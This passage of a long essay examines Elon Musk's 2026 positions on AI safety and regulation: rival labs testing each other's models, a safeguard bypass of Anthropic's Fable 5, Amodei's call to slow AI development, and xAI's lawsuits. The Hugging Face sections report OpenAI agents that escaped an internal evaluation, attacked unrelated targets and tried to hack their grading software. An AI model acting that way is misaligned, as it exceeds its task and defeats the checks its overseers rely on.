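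Suppose a lab is about to release a model that can find security holes in hospital software. Its rivals start testing on Monday, and by Thursday one of them has got past the safeguards and made the model write a working attack. The developer agrees this is serious, blocks the method, lets the rivals test again and releases the model two weeks late. In this case the plan works well without needing an official to get involved.

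The developer might reply that the finding doesn't matter because older models can write the same attack. Musk's plan names no one to settle such a dispute. The rival can drop the matter or call the government, whose officials must then decide which company is right. Musk had proposed the plan because he thought it "quite difficult" for someone in government without "deep technical understanding" to know whether a model should be released, but it would still require officials to decide, though only in the hardest cases.

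Even when it works, the plan does not limit training. It would delay a new model by a week or two, far less than a pause, and a company could start building the next one during that time. In 2017, Musk wanted regulators to hold every company back until they were convinced that AI was safe.

### The Fable case

Musk said the government's recent action against Anthropic was "literally" his plan in operation. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a way past them and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The next day, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards.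 Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

The case supports Musk on one point, which is that a company's engineers, not officials, spotted the problem. It is less clear that the problem was serious. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but a security expert who read Amazon's report, Katie Moussouris, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding when it should have fixed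 the problem or paused access.

Musk's plan has no way to settle this disagreement. Anthropic writes that the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious such a bypass is, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Under the draft, a bypass counts as more serious if it gives attackers abilities they couldn't easily get elsewhere, works for many kinds of attack, takes little skill to use and is easy to find. A scale like this would greatly improve Musk's plan, because rivals could argue about a score instead of about whether to be alarmed.

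The government's testers also seem more capable than Musk suggested. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. A government can hire people with the technical training to judge a frontier model, though officials without that training would struggle, as Musk said.

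### Objections to the plan

Rivals have a conflict of interest, which Musk counted as an advantage. He argued that competitors "can keep each other honest" because they would readily point out each other's security risks. He is probably right that they would report real dangers. But a company also gains a week of sales if it delays a rival over a trivial danger, so it has an incentive to report too much. Labs that test each other repeatedly could instead learn to overlook each other's faults. Amazon's motives were hard to judge because it competes with Anthropic but has also invested at least $13 billion in it.

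As in 2023, Musk offered the Motion Picture Association as a model, saying its film ratings had worked "quite well". But the association uses a standing board of parents to rate films, not rival studios, so the comparison better fits Hassabis's plan. A mistaken film rating also does much less harm than a mistaken judgment about a cyberweapon.

Antitrust law could be another obstacle, because American companies may not make agreements with competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by five labs not to release anything without each other's approval might break that rule even if they meant well, though sharing news of a security hole is unlikely to. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding. Musk's version is legally safer because each company would still decide for itself when to release, but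 that also means nobody could make a company wait.

Nobody could make a company join, either. Six large companies already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but they don't show each other unreleased models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, points out that xAI isn't a member. Musk could have joined the existing arrangement before proposing a more demanding one. He did say that, "for the good of the world", he would talk to Sam Altman, whom he had been fighting in court.

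The last step needs a government with the power to act, and Musk said it should have one. In June officials had to rely on export controls. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Those controls would also have made it illegal for Anthropic to let a Chinese lab test Fable without government approval, so Musk's plan to include Chinese companies would need the US government's cooperation from the start. That cooperation would be valuable because several Chinese labs publish their models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model after that.

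### The Hugging Face disclosure

Musk recorded the interview on Monday, 20 July. The next day, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) gives the correct recording date but wrongly places the interview's release before the disclosure. The interview came out on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and viewers that day could easily have taken "enjoy the ride" as his answer to the news.

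The break-in also exposed a gap in his plan. Rivals would start testing a model only when it was nearly ready for release, but OpenAI's models broke out during an internal evaluation. Regular calls might have spread the warning sooner, but only after OpenAI noticed the problem.

On Wednesday Musk replied on X to a user's summary of recent AI advances, which included the attack. He wrote, "We are in the Singularity," as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and drives change too fast for people to predict or control. In the interview Musk had praised the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the idea and looks forward to it, though the word can also express alarm.

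His November reply to Ansari had the same form: five words, a grand phrase about the times, and no opinion on what anyone should do. One earlier post is weak evidence, but it makes it somewhat more likely that "It's a Brave New World" was a remark on how strange things had become rather than mockery of her.

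## September 2026: Musk backs a call to slow AI development

Seven weeks after The Economist published his advice to "enjoy the ride", Musk endorsed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei had made the call in an essay posted on his website on 12 September 2026. Musk's endorsement is the best reason to think he might have sympathized with Ansari two months later, but Amodei asked for much less than she did.

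### What Amodei proposed

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two developments that summer had persuaded him. AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

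The other development was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the software that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried about a later, more capable group behaving as badly. He wrote that within six to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under remote control. This is one expert's forecast, and nobody can test it safely. He added that Anthropic had had similar, milder incidents, and that every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

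Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators. Each company would give a team from an organization such as METR, the nonprofit that investigated the break-in, continuous access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and he called on governments to require the other frontier companies to do the same.

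A slowdown would depend on these evaluators. If five labs promise to wait six months between generations of models, each has a reason to start early in secret, and each knows the others do too. An evaluator who works inside a lab can see whether a large training run has begun.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support. Stanciuc describes Amodei's request to Washington as one for an antitrust waiver. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify their compliance.

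Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and promised that progress would "still seem fast". It is hard to achieve both if the danger is as close as he fears. If the critical level is a year away at the current pace, the labs would have to work at half speed to gain an extra year, which might still seem fast. If it is six months away and they want two extra years, they would have to spread six months of progress over 30 months, a fifth of their current speed.

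### "Dario is right"

Musk answered within hours. His whole response on X was "Dario is right", according to Gupta. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Musk followed it with his warnings from earlier years and repeated that artificial general intelligence is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons.

These three words are much clearer than his reply to Ansari, but they don't show which parts of a long essay he meant. Amodei also wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared learning from them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, so he presumably didn't mean that Amodei was right about everything, unless he had changed his mind about the letter.

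Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed. In a post reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), he called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that "we will do the same". Musk made no such promise, and there is no sign that xAI invited evaluators in, postponed a model or otherwise changed its plans that month.

Musk had been less receptive a few days earlier. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused the company of "gambling with our lives" in posts that received hundreds of millions of views. Musk called the affair a "psy op" and thought the resignation seemed "like a setup", as Legum reports in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026). But he then took credit for having raised the alarm long ago, and more or less agreed that AI had about a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction. He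 had avoided the same question in July.

He returned to the subject on Monday, 14 September, when he appeared with SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, on the All-In Podcast, a technology and politics show. "The danger of AI is very significant at this point," he said. When many people at Anthropic and OpenAI say their models are very dangerous, he added, "I think we should believe them." Musk treated their warnings as honest rather than as advertising, which is notable because he competes with both companies and had fought OpenAI in court that year.

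He proposed the same remedy as in July. SmokingJoe (2026) posted a summary of the episode in *Elon Musk & Gwynne Shotwell on AI Risks and Peer Review*, a thread on the forum Free Republic. It describes Musk asking the major AI companies to test each other's models for safety and deception, and comparing this to film ratings. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that he called for a law, and the comparison suggests that he did not, since Hollywood introduced its ratings in 1968 partly to head off government censorship.

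Two days after saying that Amodei was right, Musk recommended a weaker plan than Amodei's, though a company could adopt both. Musk's plan would only delay releases, whereas Amodei's evaluators would watch the company build the model and might have noticed the Hugging Face attack while it was happening.

On the same show, he and Shotwell discussed Terafab, a project in Austin to secure a supply of chips, and she talked about putting supercomputers in orbit. Musk was clearly not planning for less AI, but someone can build computing capacity and still favor a slower pace of training, because the same chips also run existing models for customers.

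### Where the endorsement meets Ansari's demand

Musk's position was closest to Ansari's on regulation. Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. If Musk meant to endorse that too, he was supporting at least one binding rule for his own company, which would fit his support for SB 1047 in 2024.

A slowdown and a pause can delay AI by the same amount. In the example above, labs that work at a fifth of their normal speed for 30 months end up where they would be after a two-year pause and six months at full speed. But a slowdown gives researchers a series of slightly stronger models to study, and Amodei considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In a pause, they study the same models for two years and then have six months to deal with all the new ones. A pause has the advantage that the most dangerous models arrive only at the end. It is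 also easier to enforce, because any training run above the limit breaks the rule, while inspectors enforcing a slowdown have to measure how fast capability is growing.

Ansari also wanted Congress to compel the companies. Amodei's coordination among companies mostly needs the government's permission, and an antitrust exemption would not bind a company that declined to join or later withdrew. That coordination might still require Congress, though, because the surest way to get an exemption is a statute. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but state governments and private plaintiffs could still sue. So Musk could have wanted something from the new Congress other than what Ansari proposed.

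The plan Musk endorsed would not ban superintelligence. Amodei opens his essay by predicting that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he wants to reach that future more carefully. He comes closest to a ban when he doubts whether anyone should pursue recursive self-improvement, one of the most likely routes to superintelligence. In November he went further, proposing legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). But in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

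Amodei's position shows that someone can campaign for a slowdown and ask Congress to legislate while rejecting two of Ansari's three demands. Musk may not share all of Amodei's views, but his July remark about not pressing a stop button suggests that he had similar doubts. His September endorsement makes it more likely that he welcomed Ansari's call for regulation, but it is little evidence of his view on the pause and no evidence that he supported the ban.

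### Trump's rejection

Trump rejected the idea the next day, Sunday, when reporters asked him about it at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. According to Stanciuc, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", then complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that on Monday he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

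Trump gave no reason to think the dangers won't happen. His point about China is more serious, because Amodei claims that a coordinated strategy would gain time without sacrificing the American lead. If American labs are a year from the critical level and halve their speed, they would reach it in 24 months. Chinese companies, which the Commerce Department estimated in May were eight months behind, would reach it first, in 20 months, if they kept their present pace. Amodei's claim therefore depends on an agreement with China or on export controls that hold Chinese companies back further, and he supports both. It could also hold if Chinese progress depends on copying American models, because Chinese companies would then slow down too.

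The president's rejection was also less final than it sounded. In November, Amodei cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he said advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

Grech exaggerated when he wrote on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had said a word in defense of their position since Trump attacked it. Musk had told the podcast on Monday that people should believe the labs' warnings. But that was a defense of the claim that AI is dangerous, and there is no sign that he defended the slowdown itself or criticized Trump for dismissing it. He also kept donating to Trump's party that autumn. Either a slowdown mattered less to him than a Republican Congress, or he didn't think the election would decide whether one happened.

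### Sacks's argument for slowing down without help

David Sacks made a more careful case against the plan. He chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March, and is one of the original hosts of All-In. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had no objection to the two companies slowing down, but objected to their asking for something in return. He argued that they are the frontier, so they can set its pace whenever they like. He accused them of wanting the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability, the rules that let people sue the maker of a harmful product. He also questioned whether METR was independent.

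Sacks is right that any lab can slow down tomorrow without asking anyone. But he also told the two companies that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was to agree with each other not to build it, and antitrust law makes that kind of agreement risky. If each lab decides separately, they avoid the legal problem, but each has to trust the other not to race ahead. Musk told the governors in 2017 that this is why even a worried company keeps going.

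Sacks's worry about a cartel is still reasonable. If labs could legally agree on the pace of progress, they could also use their meetings to keep prices high or shut out small rivals. People who disagree with him about most things share this worry. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), an article in the liberal magazine Washington Monthly, calls the request for an exemption a ruse. A narrow exemption that required officials to attend the meetings and banned discussion of prices or customers would reduce the danger.

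Product liability is a weaker answer to the risk Amodei described. It can prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for damage takes more care, and Europe is relying on it too. Constantin notes that from 9 December, EU rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. But a company can't pay more than it has. If a botnet did several hundred billion dollars of damage, the lawsuits could bankrupt the developer and leave most victims without compensation. A developer that knows this has less reason to guard against the largest accidents, including extinction, after which nobody would be left to sue.

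Sacks told CBS News that safety was up to the developers and said, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). If he is right that the fears are overblown, liability may be enough, since it handles ordinary harms fairly well. So his disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how bad an accident could be.

### Is safety a smokescreen?

Judd Legum, a journalist who writes a newsletter about Musk and other billionaires, doubted the executives' motives. He called Amodei's solutions "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own development. He also found the timing suspicious. The American companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in data centers, while Chinese rivals were offering models with many of the same capabilities at a fraction of the cost. Legum quoted the venture capitalist Roger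 McNamee, who thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were in "panic mode" before their planned stock market listings and that they wanted the government to ban competing open-source products in the name of safety.

The complaint about weak remedies was largely fair in September. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, argues that supervisors can change how banks behave because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, whereas a voluntary evaluator has no such power (Karpf, 2026, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). A METR employee who found a dangerous training run at Anthropic could report it, but Anthropic could carry on anyway. Amodei had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, which would partly fix this, and by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Admitting them is a real concession, but it doesn't show that the company had slowed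 down.

McNamee's theory explains less. Amodei's three steps would not directly ban open-source models, and the evaluators would first burden the companies that proposed them. Altman had announced on 11 September that OpenAI would not go public that year because of "everything happening with [AI] safety", an odd step if he was trying to rescue the listing. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic did not postpone its own listing. In a longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Common standards could well help the leading companies later, if small developers can't afford to meet them.

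A self-interested warning can still be true, and the case for a slowdown doesn't rest only on chief executives. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, and by Stanciuc's count, 1,134 AI lab employees signed a July letter urging the government to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Many of them probably own shares in their companies, but they had less control over a stock market listing than Altman or Amodei and signed two months before the executives spoke.

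Musk had business reasons both to oppose and to support a slowdown. SpaceX sells computing capacity to Anthropic, as Legum notes, and Anthropic may rent fewer chips if it trains fewer models. But xAI competes with Anthropic, which Musk had described in July as the leader. As in 2017 and 2023, he was supporting restraint while his own lab was behind. He could have eased some of the suspicion about his motives by offering METR the same access to xAI that Altman had offered at OpenAI, which would have reduced xAI's privacy somewhat without delaying its training.

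## What Musk's AI company has done about AI laws and superintelligence

Musk could make an offer like that almost alone, because he controls the company that owns xAI. xAI took over X in March 2025 and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so one company now owns Grok, its data centers and X, where Musk answered Ansari. SpaceX went public in June. According to its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk would hold a majority of the votes, and only the owners of a special class of shares, most of which he would own, could remove him as chief executive.

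In 2017 Musk told the governors that shareholders would push even a company worried about AI to move faster. SpaceX's shareholders can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money, but they can't outvote him. Few people who run a frontier lab have as much freedom to slow it down.

### What a pause would cost SpaceX

SpaceX spends most of its investment budget on AI. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that the company spent $10.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, including $7.72 billion on AI. The AI division lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in that quarter. Its revenue had risen sharply by the third quarter, when *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) puts it at $7.56 billion, just over half of SpaceX's total. The division's revenue includes income from Grok and X and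 from leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Capital spending that quarter reached $19.6 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

Some of this revenue would continue during a pause on training, because Anthropic and Google would still need chips to run the models they already sell, and people would still pay for Grok. But the labs that stopped training would all have spare chips at the same time, so rents for computing capacity would probably fall. SpaceX would also have to keep paying its suppliers, because it has multi-year contracts with cloud companies that it can't cancel, and it owed $29.1 billion at the end of March. If its AI equipment lasts five years, each idle year would waste about $1.5 billion of what it bought in the first quarter alone.

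A superintelligence ban would hurt the company less at first, since it could keep training models below the legal limit, but would threaten SpaceX's later plans more. The company wants to put data centers in orbit, and it warned investors that if demand for AI slowed materially, data centers on the ground might be enough. Analysts cited by Gerut expect its capital spending to rise from about $70 billion this year to $197.4 billion in 2028. A company would probably not spend that much if it expected a law to keep AI near its present level.

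SpaceX also told investors in June that its dealings with the government could depend on which party controlled Congress. Federal agencies supplied about a fifth of its revenue in 2025. In its first public filing, in May, the company named the European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York as particular risks for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). In an earlier draft, seen by the Reuters reporters Satter, Wang and Dastin, the company warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images from xAI.

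These prospectus warnings show that Musk had a commercial reason to dislike a Democratic Congress, whether or not it ever voted on a pause. That fits the reading of his reply as a complaint about the election. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so the warnings don't show how worried he was.

### The argument for building first

In August 2026, Musk spoke to the staff of Cursor, a maker of coding tools that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. He told them that AI would inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build such systems before other companies did. The Information reported the remarks. Landymore (2026) ridiculed them in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asking why it matters who builds the technology first if nobody can control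 it.

Who builds a superintelligence could matter a great deal even if no one can control it, just as upbringing makes a difference to adult children whose parents can't control them. Musk had said in July that he couldn't control a superintelligence but hoped to give it good values. If a system keeps the values it starts with, and someone is going to build it regardless, a developer with a better way of instilling values should try to finish before one with a worse way. Musk may have said some of this to the staff, since Landymore had only another publication's paraphrase to work from.

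But every lab can make the same argument, and Musk had already used similar reasoning to justify both OpenAI and xAI. At most one lab can have the best method, and if they all believe they have it, they will race faster.

Suppose four labs are racing, and each has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins. A more careful lab, with a 10 percent chance, joins them. If all five are equally likely to win, the overall risk falls from 20 to 18 percent. But if the extra competition makes every lab cut its safety testing, and each lab's risk rises by three percentage points, the overall risk becomes 21 percent, which is higher than if the careful lab had stayed out.

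There is also little evidence that xAI is more careful than its rivals. Landymore, who is hostile to Musk, points out that Grok has produced racist posts and called itself an incarnation of Adolf Hitler. The investigations that SpaceX disclosed are a less partisan sign of trouble. A chatbot's failures don't prove that xAI would handle a superintelligence badly, but Musk needs a reason to think it would do better than other labs, and curiosity as a guiding value is still only a proposal.

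Musk's argument also depends on the claim that someone will build superintelligence anyway. An enforceable worldwide ban would make that claim false, so he could accept the argument for building first and still welcome a ban that also stopped his rivals. An American law would stop OpenAI and Anthropic but not Chinese companies, which is the reason he had given in July for thinking that nobody could stop AI.

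### What he argued about safety in court

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was also partly about who could be trusted to build AI. The trial began in Oakland on 28 April 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*, Musk claimed that he had given $38 million to OpenAI as a nonprofit for developing AI safely, and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman betrayed this mission by turning it into a for-profit company.

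Nonprofit status matters for safety because a nonprofit has no shareholders who lose money when it holds back a dangerous model. But a nonprofit still has to pay for chips, and one that can't afford them may have no frontier model to make safe. Musk's argument also applies to his own company, because xAI already belonged to SpaceX, which was then preparing to sell shares.

Musk told the jury that in the worst case AI could kill everyone. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers interrupted him, and after the jury left she told him and his lawyers not to talk about extinction again. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury unanimously rejected his claims because he had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI gave up its commitment to safety. Musk called the decision a technicality and said he would appeal.

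### From SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI

On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official documents and stop using the older terms. Musk was at the White House that day for a lunch on the subject. The following Sunday, a user on X asked whether SpaceXAI, the unit's name since July, could become SpaceXSI. *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Musk answered, "Yes, we will make that change." Earlier that day, he had announced on X that AI was over and SI was an improvement. He gave no date for the renaming, but SpaceX had renamed the division "Super Intelligence" by the time it published its results on 20 October.

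Musk was answering a call to ban superintelligence a month after announcing his company's new name. Trump had by then given the word a second, much broader meaning, although the new name makes the demand sound like a ban on Musk's company. Under Trump's order, "super intelligence" covers the same technology that federal law already defines as AI, Constantin writes, citing a privacy professionals' association. The term could therefore include a program that sorts a department's mail.

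Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a separate legal definition for the term. Ansari posted more than three weeks before that deadline, so the official meaning was probably still just "AI" when Musk replied to her.

The order doesn't change what Ansari's ban would cover. A president can tell agencies which words to use, but Congress defines the terms in its own laws, and the Sanders–Casar bill includes a definition. The order could still confuse the public debate. If agencies call ordinary software "super intelligence," opponents of the ban can tell voters that Democrats want to outlaw the programs their hospitals use. Supporters would then have to explain that the bill means something else, and its definition is already vague.

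The new name is also weaker evidence of Grok's abilities than it appears. The government was applying the term broadly, so Musk could adopt it without believing that his chatbot is smarter than humanity. Salon reported that several technology billionaires had praised Trump's rebranding, so Musk may have been following the president as much as announcing a goal.

But no order required companies to change their names, and Musk also described SpaceX as a superintelligence company. He had wanted xAI to reach superintelligence since 2023. He is unlikely to have welcomed a permanent ban on superintelligence a month after putting the word in the company's name. He could more plausibly have welcomed a pause, because a company can aim for superintelligence and still want everyone to approach it more slowly.

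### Voluntary commitments

Musk's company has accepted some oversight when it could choose the terms. The Center for AI Safety reports that in May 2026, xAI signed a voluntary agreement letting the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed similar agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part.

On the day of Trump's order, Musk was one of six technology leaders who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for companies that build frontier models to set up internal controls and outside audits. That approach was closer to Dario Amodei's plan for evaluators than to Musk's own proposal that labs test each other's models. Since the pledge is voluntary, its value depends on which auditors xAI lets in and how much they can see.

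In the summer of 2025, xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It did not sign the code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright. xAI complained that other parts of the act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It must still meet the act's requirements on transparency and copyright, and show that it does so in some other way.

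The safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. Signing it was a real commitment, and Meta refused to sign any of the code. Signing also fit Musk's long-stated view that government should concentrate on dangers to the public as a whole.

The safety framework xAI published in August 2025 was less impressive. One of its conditions for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. The test is deliberately hard, so failing it doesn't mean a model lies half the time in ordinary use. But the limit is still very lenient for a company whose plan for safe superintelligence relies on truth-seeking. The framework was stricter about dangerous requests, so a model had to answer fewer than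 one in 20 of the queries xAI wanted it to refuse. California has required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026, so xAI has probably revised these limits.

### The lawsuit against California

xAI has gone to court against two state laws. Neither is mainly about catastrophic risk.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists some of the summary's 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected it. An illustrator who suspects that xAI trained Grok on her drawings could learn which sources to check, but the law doesn't entitle her to a list of individual works.

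xAI sued in 2025, before the law took effect. In its request for an injunction, xAI argued that the law was too vague, forced the company to speak, and took its property without compensation. The property in question is its trade secrets. The company says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

California replies that it asks only for general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a secret it would have to reveal. The state also compares the summaries to ordinary factual information about a product, which matters because courts are usually more lenient when the speech a law compels is commercial information. xAI wants "strict scrutiny", under which the state must have a compelling reason for the law and the law must closely fit that reason.

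Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by the 28th. The law remains in force.

The company's supporters have a point about the law's open-ended wording. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. But the harm so far looks small, because the summary xAI published names only broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material, and a rival could have guessed most of that.

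Critics of the lawsuit think companies disclose too little. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that accurate information about products helps people make decisions as consumers and citizens. One of its lawyers said in the institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know" about their systems. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) reports that 28 scholars and civil society organizations joined another brief supporting the law.

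Training data also has some bearing on safety, since a model trained on detailed papers about dangerous viruses may need stronger safeguards than one that wasn't. xAI's summary is too general to show whether its training data included such papers, so outside evaluators with access to the company would be far more useful for finding out.

### The lawsuit against Colorado

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination". The law covers AI that companies use for important decisions about people. KUNC's *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI in effort to block Colorado AI* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the country. Developers of "high-risk" systems would have to take reasonable care to protect people from biased results. For example, an employer's model that rejects applicants with gaps in their work history may turn away more mothers than fathers,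 even though nobody told it to consider sex. The applicants may never learn why they were rejected.

xAI argued that the law was vague, regulated business outside Colorado, and violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. It called the development of a model an "expressive act". In the company's view, the state was forcing it to change its training data and its instructions to Grok to match official opinions, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* describes.

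The Trump administration sided with xAI on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the department's first intervention in a case against a state's AI rules. The department objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups but allowed some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Defenders of the law can answer that makers of many other products already have to meet a "reasonable care" standard, and that an applicant loses the job whether or not the bias was intended.

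By May the lawsuit had led a federal court to pause enforcement, and a replacement bill in Colorado would drop the mandatory bias audits and delay the law until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026).

These lawsuits don't contradict Musk's support for SB 1047. A person can want the government to prevent catastrophes and still object to rules about copyright or bias, and there is no sign that xAI has sued over California's or New York's frontier AI laws, which deal with severe risks. The lawsuits are therefore better evidence that he would fight many of the regulations Democrats might pass than that he opposed all three of Ansari's demands, for which they are poor evidence.

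The company's claim about expression could also matter beyond Colorado. If developing a model is speech, forbidding it restricts speech much more than requiring companies to describe their data. Congress might then have to defend a pause under strict scrutiny. Preventing human extinction is about as compelling a reason as a government can have, but judges would also ask whether the law restricted more speech than necessary. A ban using the Sanders–Casar definition of superintelligence, which might cover models already on sale, would be harder to defend on that point than one limited to systems that nobody can control.
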